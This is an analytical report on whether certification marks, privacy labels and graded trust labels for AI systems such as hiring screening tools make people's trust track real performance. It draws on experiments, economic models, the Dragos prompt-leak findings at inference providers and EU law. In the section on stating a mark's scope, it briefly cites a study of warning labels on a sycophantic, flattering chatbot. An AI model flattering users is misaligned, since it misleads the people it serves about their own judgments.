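The clearest evidence that marks can reflect quality comes from car safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, crashes new cars in its own laboratory and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The insurance companies that fund it pay out when people are hurt, so they benefit from accurate ratings rather than generous ones.

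Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, found that drivers of cars with a good rating were 70% less likely to die in driver's-side crashes than drivers of cars with a poor rating, after accounting for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. Acceptable and marginal cars fell in between. The study included only drivers who had already crashed, which removes much of the advantage of driving carefully, though cautious people may still be more likely to buy safer cars.

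This rating has nearly everything the TRUSTe seal lacked. The Institute tests the product itself instead of relying on the manufacturer's account, and the test closely resembles the harm buyers want to avoid. A comparable rating for screening tools would need records of how applicants later performed at work, which are much harder to get than the equipment for a crash test.

### False and disputed marks in the AI industry

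The cases from the AI industry in 2026 concern security and data handling, not the accuracy of anyone's answers.

The best-documented case involves a label used by OpenRouter, a platform that passes its customers' requests to many inference providers, the companies that run AI models. OpenRouter labels some of the providers' endpoints (the access points for particular models) "Zero Data Retention", or ZDR. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that ZDR means a provider does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them.

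From July to November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own web links and working passwords to empty accounts, so if anyone used one, someone must have read that prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three break-ins at providers, as well as zero data retention (ZDR) settings that companies had ignored. None of the three providers knew about the break-ins until Dragos told them, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). OpenRouter removed three providers from its platform and took the ZDR label away from 125 endpoints.

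Some of the 125 labels may have been true, since Constantin notes that OpenRouter withdrew some only as a precaution. A provider may also have kept its promise not to store prompts while an attacker copied them as they arrived. The label would then have been true even though the customer's data was stolen, because it did not cover break-ins.

Other findings cast doubt on the privacy settings themselves. TrustList's *OpenRouter drops three AI inference providers after research showed leaked prompts* summarises what Dragos found at an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory. The laboratory's systems opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked for ZDR or for no data collection. Customers who asked for privacy there evidently got no more of it than anyone else. Comparing marked with unmarked cases is what matters for any mark,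 but this comparison covers a single laboratory and provides little evidence about the other providers.

The dispute over Delve, a US start-up that uses AI to help companies obtain security certificates, is harder to assess. Inc. reports that Delve promised to finish in days a process that normally takes weeks or months, and that it claimed to have over 1,000 customers. Its customers wanted certificates under standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 because large buyers often demand them. In spring 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve of producing fake compliance reports and using auditors who approved them without proper checks. The founders denied this and called it a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, but the removal doesn't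 establish that the accusations are true.

Attackers later compromised a tool from Context AI, a company that trains AI agents, and used it to get into the internal systems of Vercel, a large web-hosting company, according to the OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026). TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled Context AI's security certifications.

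Certified companies can suffer breaches even when the certificate is informative, so a breach alone does not show that the certificate was worthless. Suppose, as in the example of an informative mark at the beginning, that 89% of marked vendors and 70% of unmarked ones are sound, and that 2% of sound vendors and 10% of unsound ones suffer a breach each year. Among 1,000 marked vendors there would be about 29 breaches, 18 of them at sound companies. Among 1,000 unmarked vendors there would be about 44. A reporter could find a new breach at a certified company about every two weeks, even though the mark was a good guide. Judging Delve's certificates would require the breach rates of its customers and of similar companies without such certificates, and nobody has published them.

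Unlike the cases above, outright forgery doesn't require a lenient certifier. The Hindustan Times' *Indian origin ex-CEO of AiNet pays USD 1.8 million to resolve case* (2026) reports that the former chief executive of AiNet, a US data-centre company, paid $1.8 million in August 2026 to settle a case over an allegedly falsified certification. The certificate concerned a data centre rather than an AI system, but a badge on a screening tool would be at least as easy to copy, and an applicant would have no reason to check it.

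OpenRouter's response to the Dragos findings could make its label more informative. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, endpoints that lost their ZDR status must pass validation to get it back, and OpenRouter is adapting the researchers' method to keep testing. A provider that secretly reads prompts can't easily tell a test prompt from a real customer's, so it would risk exposure every time it opened a link in one. That should make the label harder for dishonest providers to keep than for honest ones, though a provider that stored prompts and never used them would still pass.

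## What happens to unmarked systems, and to all marks, as marks multiply

A certification mark on one screening tool can change what people think of tools without it. In an experiment with 846 people, those who had rated a marked AI system trusted an unmarked one somewhat less. As more vendors obtain marks, not having one looks worse, and having one may come to mean very little. Evidence on the effects of many marks comes mostly from economic theory and from older marks on websites and green products. No published study seems to have tested several competing AI marks at once.

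### How a marked system affects an unmarked one

De Almeida and colleagues examined this in their third experiment, whose participants were selected to resemble the UK population. Each participant rated two AI systems. In the high-stakes version, one system judged job applications and the other university applications. In the low-stakes version, one recommended songs and the other television series. Some participants saw the label with seven principles on the first system and no label on the second, while the others saw no label on either.

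| Average rating (1 to 7) | Label on the first system only | No label on either system |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, first system | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| Cognitive trust, second system | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Affective trust, first system | 4.69 | 3.75 |
| Affective trust, second system | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use, first system | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| Intention to use, second system | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The second system had no label in either group, but people who had seen a labelled system rated the second one 0.29 points lower on both competence and their willingness to use it. These differences are each just under a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference in affective trust was smaller and could be due to chance. The label raised cognitive trust in the labelled system nearly three times as much as it lowered cognitive trust in the unlabelled one.

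De Almeida and colleagues combined the high-stakes and low-stakes versions for this comparison because stakes had not changed the label's effect on the first system. The experiment therefore can't show whether a job applicant penalises an unmarked tool more than a music listener does.

It also doesn't show how much trust a system loses when people learn that it has no label, because everyone who rated a system had read that some AI systems have a label for trustworthy AI. Every unlabelled system also came with a sentence saying that it had not received the label. Both groups therefore knew that the second system lacked a label, so the difference between them presumably came from the contrast with a labelled system.

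For the same reason, the 0.79-point gap in cognitive trust between labelled and unlabelled first systems could partly be a loss of trust in the unlabelled one rather than a gain for the labelled one. In everyday use, vendors don't announce that they lack a mark, so a job applicant would have to notice its absence.

The order of the two systems raises another doubt. The paper calls the labelled system the first one but also reports that half of the participants saw the systems in reverse order. If the label stayed with the same system, half of the label group rated the unlabelled system before seeing any label, so contrast could not explain their ratings.

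### What a missing mark means

A vendor may lack a mark because its tool failed the assessment or would fail it. The tool may also be too new to have been assessed, or the vendor too small to afford an assessment. Or the vendor may have no use for the mark, perhaps because its customers already trust it or because the scheme doesn't cover its kind of product. Only the first reason should make a recruiter think worse of the tool.

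The most likely reason a system lacks the mark depends on how common the mark is. In the earlier example, 80% of vendors were sound, and sound vendors were twice as likely as unsound ones to hold the mark. The table keeps both assumptions and changes only how many vendors hold the mark.

| Sound vendors with the mark | Unsound vendors with the mark | Marked vendors that are sound | Unmarked vendors that are sound |
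|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3% | 89% | 79% |
| 60% | 30% | 89% | 70% |
| 95% | 47.5% | 89% | 28% |

The figure for marked vendors stays at 89% however common marks are, but an unmarked vendor is almost as likely to be sound as the average vendor when marks are rare, and much less likely when nearly every sound vendor has one. If few AI vendors hold a particular mark, as is likely when it is new, a recruiter who thinks much less of a tool for lacking it is probably making a mistake, which hurts new and small vendors most. De Almeida and colleagues warn that the harm to unlabelled systems grows if certification is slow or certifiers distribute labels unfairly.

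#### When the label is a warning

If people take a label as a warning, its absence reassures them. Labels on AI-generated images can have this effect, even though they indicate only where an image came from. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2025 survey in which 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judged 24 social media posts. Each post paired a true or false claim with a real photo or an AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

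When labels were used, people were more likely to believe false claims beside real photos (p = 0.002). The regression results imply that they rejected these claims about three percentage points less often. They rejected false claims beside AI images about three points more often, as the labels intended, but also believed true claims beside AI images about five points less often. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (d′ fell from 0.47 to 0.41).

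One explanation is the "implied truth effect", in which people assume a platform has flagged everything false, so they take whatever it hasn't flagged to be true. Labels may also have drawn attention to AI fakes and away from older tricks, such as using a real photo out of context. The effect is small, and Altay and Gilardi's earlier study of AI labels on news headlines found no such spillover.

Something similar could happen with AI systems. If a regulator put warnings on screening tools with known biases, an applicant might assume that a tool without a warning had passed a check, even though nobody had examined it.

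### The Groucho effect

In these examples, people know how well the mark indicates quality. A recruiter who sees an unfamiliar badge usually doesn't know how hard it is to get, so he has to judge the tool and the badge at the same time. In *Label Confusion*, Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) analyse this problem mathematically and call the result the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he did not want to join a club that would have him as a member.

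Suppose the recruiter thinks a mark is equally likely to be strict or easy. A good tool can meet either standard, while a poor tool can meet only the easy one, and every vendor that qualifies takes the mark. From the vendor's reputation, he puts the chance that its tool is good at 20%. He then sees the mark on it and reasons as follows:

1. If the standard is easy, the tool is certain to qualify. If it is strict, the tool qualifies only if it is good, which has a 20% chance.
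2. The overall chance of seeing the mark is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.
3. The chance that the standard is easy rises from 50% to 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 83%.
4. The chance that the tool is good rises only from 20% to 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 33%.

| Vendor's reputation | Chance the tool is good, before seeing the mark | After seeing the mark | After, if he knew the mark was strict | Chance that the mark is easy |
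|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 95% | 100% | 53% |
| Middling | 50% | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Doubtful | 20% | 33% | 100% | 83% |

A doubtful vendor that has built a good tool needs the mark most, since a strict mark that everyone understood would raise its chance from 20% to 100%. But the recruiter doesn't know how strict the mark is, so most of that benefit disappears. Middling vendors gain the most, as they do in Harbaugh and colleagues' calculations.

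The website experiments on the trust tipping point only partly fit the model. As it predicts, seals did little for sites that already looked trustworthy. But they helped sites that looked untrustworthy, where the model predicts that visitors will become suspicious of the seal. The likely reason is that buyers in the model think carefully about why a vendor has a mark, which a busy job applicant probably won't do. The Groucho effect may therefore be weaker in practice than in theory. That would be bad for users, because people who never question an easily obtained mark will trust its holders too much.

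A doubtful vendor can also make a mark less convincing on other vendors' tools. After seeing the mark on the doubtful vendor's tool, the recruiter thinks the mark is 83% likely to be easy to earn. If he then sees it on a middling vendor's tool, he puts the chance that the tool is good at 55% instead of 67%. When there are several marks, reputable companies therefore have a reason to avoid those that doubtful companies hold, and doubtful companies have a reason to copy the reputable ones. Harbaugh and colleagues note that new eco-labels often try to sign up the most respected companies first. TRUSTe also began with reputable companies.

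### Ten marks instead of one

Green products show how far marks can multiply. The website ecolabelling.org tracked 363 labelling schemes when Harbaugh and colleagues wrote, including more than 30 for forest products and more than 100 for food. Non-governmental organisations ran 209 of the 363, industry groups 59, governments 53 and for-profit companies 42. The FSC label for forest products came from an environmental organisation, and the similar-looking SFI label came from an industry-backed one.

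More marks might be expected to give buyers more information, since a vendor could choose the strictest mark it qualifies for. In the model, the opposite happens if buyers can't tell which marks are strict, because any mark then proves only that the product met the easiest standard. Suppose that quality and strictness both run from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that a product qualifies for a mark if its quality is at least as high as the mark's strictness. With n marks, the expected quality of a product is

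(n + 3) ÷ (2n + 4) if it has a mark, and 1 ÷ (n + 2) if it has none.

| Number of marks | Products that qualify for at least one | Expected quality with a mark | Expected quality without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.54 | 0.08 |

A buyer who knew nothing about a product would expect a quality of 0.5. When ten marks exist, seeing one on the product raises that estimate by only 0.04, while seeing none lowers it by 0.42. Vendors then have to pay for a mark mainly to avoid being judged low quality.

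This holds only if buyers expect vendors to have a mark. Suppose a mark costs a vendor the equivalent of 0.1 on the quality scale. With ten marks and buyers who expect one, every vendor that qualifies will pay, because it would lose 0.46 without one. If buyers don't expect a mark, a vendor gains only 0.04 by getting one, so none will pay, and buyers will have no reason to start expecting marks. Both situations are stable. A recruiter may therefore not know whether an unmarked tool would fail every assessment or whether vendors of such tools don't bother with marks. With a single mark at the same price, only the first situation is stable, because a vendor would gain 0.17 by getting the mark even if nobody expected it.

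The problem is that buyers don't know the standards, not that there are many marks. If they knew how strict each of the ten marks was, they could judge a product's quality quite precisely from its mark.

Buyers can also find out more than the model assumes. *But What Does it Mean?* (Heyes, Kapur and colleagues, 2018) models buyers who can spend effort on learning what each green label means, and finds complex effects on prices, market shares and the environment. An employer choosing a tool for thousands of applications has a good reason to make that effort, but an applicant who will use the tool once has almost none. It is easier to look at who runs the label. An article in LSE Business Review (2018) reports on a study of 352 eco-labels in OECD countries, which assessed the rules of 189 of them and found that the type of sponsor is a useful cue to how strong the rules are. At least for green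 labels, this supports people who care more about the certifier's identity than about its methods.

Another remedy is to make one mark the standard choice. If buyers expect every vendor that qualifies for the mark to obtain it, they can draw conclusions from its absence, even if they don't know exactly how strict it is. Harbaugh and colleagues call such a mark "focal". They give the German Blue Angel and the Nordic Swan as examples, since companies used these eco-labels more widely than the EU's own label in almost all product categories. They also argue that environmental groups might do better to accept a less demanding label if it is more likely to become focal.

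### How people react to doubtful and numerous seals

In the model, a mark can become worthless, but it never makes a product look worse than no information at all. Real marks may have that effect. Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024), in *Why so skeptical?*, cite a survey in which some consumers trusted a website less when it displayed a seal. They argue that earlier research missed such reactions because it mostly used well-known seals and introduced them favourably. The MyJob experiments had the same weakness because they included favourable text about the certifier.

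Lins and colleagues define scepticism towards a seal as doubt about its claim combined with mistrust of the organisation that issued it. In their online experiment with 757 people, participants became sceptical when they considered the seal unreliable or its issuer not credible. Sceptical participants mistrusted the website's owner more, felt less protected, and were more likely to think the owner was trying to manipulate them. An honest vendor that pays for a seal, typically $2,500 to $75,000 a year, could therefore lose trust because of something the certifier did.

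This could explain how one bad mark harms others, if a scandal makes people suspicious of seals in general. But the experiment was about doubts over a seal and its issuer, not the number of seals on the market, so it can't show that people become more sceptical as marks multiply.

Cross-Border Magazine's *Online shoppers trust all trustmarks* describes a study in which websites seemed more trustworthy the more trustmarks they carried. The researchers also invented a trustmark, which scored higher on awareness than an existing one. The article gives few details of the study, so the evidence is weak.

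The two findings are compatible because one concerns several marks on the same website and the other concerns competing marks on the market. A shopper may be impressed by a site with five seals and still not know which of two rival seals is stricter. If people do add marks up, a vendor could look better with five easy-to-get marks than with one strict mark.

### New AI marks

Private AI marks are already appearing in several forms. On 5 November 2026 the Chicago company AIQA Global launched the AIQA Certified Product Seal. Its *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026) describes the seal as something buyers can check for and the company as the first independent AI governance ratings firm. Codema, a private ratings firm in Milan and Berlin, is developing its own standard for rating AI systems continuously throughout their life cycle, and describes its model as the first of its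 kind.

Other schemes certify organisations. ABC, a British company that audits magazine and newspaper circulation, works with its partner AAM to offer an ethical AI certification for media and advertising. ABC says the scheme will help organisations demonstrate responsible AI practices and give consumers, advertisers and regulators more confidence in how those organisations use AI. In June 2026, the online form company Typeform announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate under a headline about "responsible AI management" (Typeform, 2026).

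A recruiter could soon be comparing one tool that has a product seal, another whose vendor has a management certificate, and a third that has a continuous rating. Even if all three certifiers did excellent work, the recruiter couldn't rank the tools by their marks, because the marks cover different things. The names also make the differences hard to see, since "governance", "ethical" and "responsible" could each describe nearly any of these schemes.

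Researchers have not yet studied this situation directly. In the closest studies, Kahdan and colleagues had participants compare many hypothetical certificates, and Blösser and Weihrauch had pilot participants rate every type of certifier. But these participants read descriptions that explained how the certificates or certifiers differed, while a recruiter looking at rival badges has to guess how they differ. The experiment by de Almeida and colleagues used only one label. We therefore do not know whether the Groucho effect occurs with AI marks, or whether people trust each mark less as the number of marks grows.

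### Rules that limit marks

The EU now restricts marks for green and ethical products. Since 27 September 2026, under Directive (EU) 2024/825, companies may show consumers a sustainability label only if a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme. The scheme must be open to all companies on fair terms and have procedures for withdrawing the label from those that break its rules. A third party independent of both the scheme's owner and the company must monitor compliance.

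The directive also bans environmental claims about a whole product when they are true of only one part or aspect. A similar rule for AI could stop a vendor from advertising a tool as "certified trustworthy" when an auditor has checked only how the vendor stores data.

In the model of multiplying marks, removing the easiest marks would help substantially. If buyers knew that no mark had a strictness below 0.4, they could infer from any mark that a product's quality was at least 0.4, and the expected quality of marked products would be at least 0.7 however many marks there were. But the directive regulates how schemes check companies and doesn't set minimum requirements for companies to meet, so a scheme with very easy requirements can stay on the market if it checks compliance properly.

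The Green Claims Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2023, was meant to limit the number of labels more directly. Authorities would have approved new private environmental labelling schemes only if their operators showed that the schemes added something to existing ones. Negotiations on the directive broke off in June 2025.

As they stand, these rules would do little about AI marks. The 2024 directive covers labels about environmental or social characteristics. An "ethical AI" badge might count as a claim about social characteristics, but a badge for accuracy or data protection probably would not. Older EU consumer law forbids companies to display any trust mark without the necessary authorisation, which covers forged AI marks but not badges that vendors invent. Both sets of rules also protect only consumers, so they exclude a business that buys a screening tool for hiring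 and the job applicants who see its badge but aren't buying anything.

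## How to design and test a mark so that trust follows performance

A well-designed certification mark would lead a recruiter to trust an accurate screening tool more than an inaccurate one. A certifier could give the mark several levels, print error rates on it, state what nobody checked, or add a date and a version number. People respond to levels and accuracy figures, but there is much less evidence that such features bring trust closer to a system's real performance, because few experiments have compared the two.

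### Labels with several levels

A graded label can lower trust in a product as well as raise it. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. Three-quarters of the products had a traffic-light label, with green, yellow or red showing how well the product met the same seven requirements for trustworthy AI that the longer MyJob label listed. Trust, acceptance, intention to use and willingness to pay all rose as the colour improved. Participants' opinion of the brand did not change, perhaps because they saw each brand with its label only once.

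Pfeuffer assigned the traffic-light colours at random and deliberately did not explain how the seven requirements combined into one colour. The experiment shows that people understand a traffic light and change their ratings in response, but because the colours did not reflect quality, it can't show that their trust became more accurate.

In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) had earlier shown 102 people the same traffic light as a label for data security and privacy only. Trust again rose with the label's level. Pfeuffer suggests that such labels may work whatever their exact criteria. That would be bad for calibration, because a green light for data protection might raise trust about as much as one that also covered accuracy.

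In the 2025 study, some labels gave the level in words instead of traffic-light colours. People trusted products with the written labels more, but would pay more for products with the coloured ones. Pfeuffer recommends written labels for increasing trust, but both formats contained the same information, so the extra trust had no basis in the product. A better reason to choose a format would be that it helps people tell good products from bad ones, and the two did not differ systematically in this.

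In both studies, people rated unlabelled products about the same as products with a middle-level label. Pfeuffer considers this an unjustified bias and argues for mandatory graded labels. The rating may have been sensible, since red, yellow and green were equally common in the experiment and the middle was the best guess about an unlabelled product. But the same rating would be a mistake if vendors could choose whether to show their grade. For example, if people correctly expected a green tool to be right 90% of the time, a yellow one 75% and a red one 60%, a vendor with a red grade would leave the label off. People would then expect its tool to be right 75% of the time, which is 15 percentage points too high. This is a good argument for making a graded label mandatory, or at least for publishing every grade.

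### One overall grade or several

A single grade can hide the property that matters most to the user. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer and colleagues showed 16 interviewees two prototype labels for AI models that classify images. The labels looked like the EU's energy label and gave these results:

| | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | A | C |
| Images classified correctly | 63.2% | 81.3% |
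| Robustness to corrupted images | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Energy per image (watt-seconds) | 0.61 | 1.64 |
| Time per image (seconds) | 1.29 | 2.35 |

The model with the A, MobileNetV3Small, gets 37 of every 100 images wrong, and the model with the C gets 19 wrong. MobileNetV3Small has the better grade because it is faster and uses less energy. It may be the right choice for a phone app that sorts holiday photos, but a buyer who took the A as a sign of accuracy would get about twice as many errors as with the other model.

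The labels showed the separate figures, but interviewees still had trouble with them. One wanted to know how much weight each property had in the overall grade. Another took "robustness" to mean that the model rarely makes things up, a problem that these image classifiers don't have. Several didn't notice that the icons were colour-coded until the second label appeared. A job applicant who sees only one label could easily miss such details.

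Most interviewees liked the labels' simplicity. They made more than 50 remarks about how the labels would help with decisions, and found them much quicker to read than research papers or technical documentation. More experienced interviewees also wanted the detail that a label leaves out. Suggestions included a second page explaining the measures and an interactive version in which users set their own weights. Fischer and colleagues warn that adjustable weights could also help someone conceal a model's weaknesses. For example, a vendor could advertise the grade from the most flattering weights. A certifier could prevent this by fixing the weights for any advertised grade, or by capping the overall grade at the accuracy grade.

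The labels also changed what people talked about. The interviewees hardly mentioned energy use when they described what they needed from AI, but after seeing it on the labels, they discussed how much accuracy they would give up to save energy. A label for screening tools that showed data protection and energy use but not accuracy might lead an employer to overlook accuracy when comparing tools. This evidence is only suggestive, because the interviewees had volunteered for a study of AI labels, five were former colleagues of the researchers, and some may have mentioned energy because they thought they should.

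### Saying what nobody assessed

A mark could carry a sentence such as "This mark covers data protection. Nobody has checked how often the tool is right." In the experiments on medicines, short explanations at the moment of choice changed some people's decisions. The certificate for the imaginary investment adviser included a similar disclaimer and did not raise trust. But no group saw the certificate without the disclaimer, so we don't know whether the disclaimer was the reason.

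Ventura and colleagues tested a related kind of statement with a real AI system that classifies skin lesions. Before 418 people in the UK rated its predictions, some of them learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the system's prediction. The researchers then compared people's ratings with six measures of the system's actual performance, such as overall accuracy and the share of cancers found. The gap between people's accuracy estimates and actual performance differed significantly between those who had read about the weakness and the least-informed group on four of the six measures. The gap for trust in individual predictions differed significantly on three, and the gap for general trust in the system on none once the researchers had accounted for differences between the groups.

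The cases people saw explained about 33% of the variation in how far off their accuracy estimates were, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than information, but part of this gap probably comes from how they calculated it. If everyone guessed 70%, people whose cases were 80% accurate would be off by 10 points and people whose cases were 50% accurate would be off by 20, even though the cases had not affected anyone's guess. In the estimates themselves, the cases explained 6.8% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.0%. The introduction may therefore affect what people believe almost as much as the cases do.

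A statement about a mark's scope, unlike a warning about a weakness, gives no reason to think badly of the system. A recruiter who reads that nobody checked a tool's accuracy should go back to roughly what he believed about it before he saw the mark. If he instead concludes that the tool must be inaccurate, the statement has corrected his misreading of the mark but led him to another unsupported conclusion.

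The sentence might also change what people say without changing what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, the warnings that lowered trust in a flattering chatbot had no significant effect on how right people thought they were in a real conflict (0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations) or on their willingness to repair the relationship. The researchers suggest that general warnings may fail because people don't feel the warnings apply to them. For an applicant with a foreign degree, "nobody has checked how this tool reads foreign diplomas" might work better than "accuracy not assessed".

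### Error rates for the intended use

Accuracy figures have stronger evidence than most other features, mainly from the speed-dating experiments. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier research in which a model's stated and actual accuracy influenced trust more than its confidence did.

A label's usefulness depends on which figure it reports. The screening tool in an earlier example was 92% accurate but turned away 60 of every 100 qualified applicants, and the second figure is much more useful to an applicant. A label should also describe the people on whom the certifier tested the tool, because an employer with many foreign applicants can't rely on a figure from tests on domestic ones.

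The loan experiment suggests that an overall accuracy figure may not help people recognise a system's mistakes. Separate figures for different kinds of case might help. For example, a mark could state that a hiring system is right for 93% of applicants with domestic diplomas and 70% of those with foreign ones, so that a recruiter would know which verdicts to check. The loan and speed-dating experiments did not test this idea, because they gave people only one overall figure.

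Accurate figures may not always produce the best decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes a 2022 study in which people decided more accurately when an AI model appeared more confident than it should have been. This makes sense if users had been ignoring good advice. But a certifier couldn't use a mark that exaggerates a system's reliability, since it would do harm wherever users already trusted the system enough, and the certifier would lose credibility once users found out.

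### Dates, versions and live certificates

The prototype labels that Fischer and colleagues showed interviewees also gave the month of issue, the software and hardware used in the test, the dataset, and a code to scan for more information. Interviewees wanted the label to show more prominently how up to date its results were. This is evidence of what people would like to see, but not of whether they would notice a date or rely less on a system whose label had an old one.

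An expiry date on a mark could mislead users. "Valid until March 2029" sounds like a promise about the whole period, but the vendor may replace the model next month. A version number identifies the certified model more precisely, but a job applicant doesn't know which version is screening her, and most people won't open a certificate to compare two numbers.

The badge could make the comparison for them by looking up the running version in the certifier's register and turning grey if nobody has assessed it. OpenRouter's removal of its privacy label from 125 endpoints shows that whoever controls the display can withdraw a mark quickly. The certifier would still depend on the vendor to report the version honestly. It would also need a rule for urgent repairs, so that vendors don't delay them to keep the mark. A notice that "version 3.2 is awaiting assessment" would be fairer than no mark.

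### Deciding before seeing the advice

A certifier could also require the tool to ask users for their own answer before it shows the AI's. Researchers call such prompts cognitive forcing functions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that they reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But when 373 people used AI recommendations to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such prompts failed, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

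*Who Does What?* (2026) cites findings that these prompts can even worsen automation bias. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. If a prompt adds a minute to each of 300 applications, it adds five hours to a recruiter's work, and he may soon start clicking any answer to get past it. Prompting him on only one application in ten would take half an hour and still give him a regular sample of cases where he and the tool disagree, though it is unclear whether that is enough to keep him alert.

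### The AI Act's oversight duty

EU law will soon require vendors to address overreliance. The AI Act's rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's annotated *Article 14*, applies to high-risk systems such as hiring tools, whose vendors must comply from December 2027. A vendor must supply its system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act defines to include overreliance.

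Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The first of their several criticisms is that it requires too little. A vendor might treat the duty as a simple notification requirement and put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. They argue that this should not be enough, because the same article requires oversight to be effective.

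The duty also falls on the vendor, although the employer controls many causes of automation bias, including workload, training and whether staff are accountable for their decisions. Knowing about automation bias doesn't give a busy recruiter time to check the tool's results. Another article requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support. Laux and Ruschemeier read this requirement as including awareness of automation bias, but the article doesn't mention it.

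Enforcement would also be difficult. One wrong decision can't prove automation bias, since a recruiter might have made the same mistake without the tool. Often nobody knows which decision was right. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a vendor that considers its hiring tool fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the vendor's threshold. A recruiter who approves this list may be relying too much on the tool, or may have good reasons to think the choice was fair.

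They also warn of the opposite error, that vendors might play it safe by making users so suspicious that they overrule good advice. They propose that the official standards behind the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, ideally covering other biases too. They suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each arrangement for human oversight in an experiment, though they expect legislators to find that too expensive to require for every high-risk system.

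Article 14 covers reliance on a system's output but does not mention the influence of the CE marking. A vendor could therefore warn of automation bias deep in the manual while displaying on every screen a mark that makes users less vigilant, as certification did at first in the bacteria experiment.

### Why a rise in trust is not enough

According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers usually test whether trust in an AI tool is appropriate by varying how trustworthy the tool is and measuring how much people rely on it. Most experiments on marks vary only the mark. They attach it to a fictional system of unknown quality, so they can measure how much trust the mark adds but not whether that added trust is appropriate.

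An invented example shows what such experiments miss. Tool A is right 90% of the time and tool B 60%, but recruiters can't tell them apart and think each is right 75% of the time. In one market, A earns a mark for accuracy, and in another, B earns a mark for privacy.

| | No mark | Accuracy mark on A | Privacy mark on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged accuracy of A (really 90%) | 75% | 88% | 65% |
| Judged accuracy of B (really 60%) | 75% | 65% | 88% |
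| Error for A (percentage points) | 15 | 2 | 25 |
| Error for B (percentage points) | 15 | 5 | 28 |
| Average error | 15 | 3.5 | 26.5 |

In both markets, the marked tool gains 13 points and the unmarked one loses 10. But a recruiter who chose the tool he trusted more would get 10 wrong verdicts per 100 applications in the market with the accuracy mark and 40 in the market with the privacy mark. Researchers who recorded only the point changes would wrongly conclude that the two marks work equally well.

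A privacy mark will sometimes be on the more accurate tool. If this is true for 60% of the pairs in which only one tool has the mark, the average error is 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 26.5 = 12.7 points. This is only slightly better than the 15 points without any mark, because people react to the mark as if it were far more informative about accuracy than it is.

### A trial with real systems

To find out what a mark does, a certifier would need real tools of known accuracy and a task with right answers. The task could be judging whether a CV meets a job's stated requirements, but not whether the applicant would have done well in the job. Each participant could use two tools, one about 90% accurate and the other about 60%, over four weekly sessions. With 20 CVs a session, split evenly between the tools, a participant would see 80 verdicts, about 20 of them wrong.

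The certifier would assess every tool against the mark's normal standard, then randomly assign participants to see no marks, a plain badge on the tools that passed, the badge with a statement of its scope, or the badge with both that statement and error rates. It should randomise people rather than tools, because a mark on one tool can change what people think of the other tool in its pair. The badge should appear as it would on a vendor's website, without a paragraph praising the certifier. Some pairs should have the badge on the more accurate tool and others on the less accurate one, so that researchers can weight the results by how often each happens in the market.

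Before the first session and after each one, participants would estimate how many of 100 CVs each tool judges correctly, with a small bonus for close estimates. These estimates would be more useful than a general trust rating, which has no correct value. They would also avoid a problem in the skin-lesion study, where ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were so strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93) that participants may not have distinguished the three.

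To measure reliance, researchers would ask participants to judge a CV, see the tool's verdict and judge again. If the tool gave a score instead of a yes or no, researchers could use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as a measure of how far people move towards the advice. Someone who goes from 40 to 60 after seeing the tool's score of 80 has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. But asking for an answer first is itself a cognitive forcing function, so it may make people rely on the tool less than they would at work. For half of the CVs, researchers should therefore show the tool's verdict immediately and count how often participants accept a wrong one.

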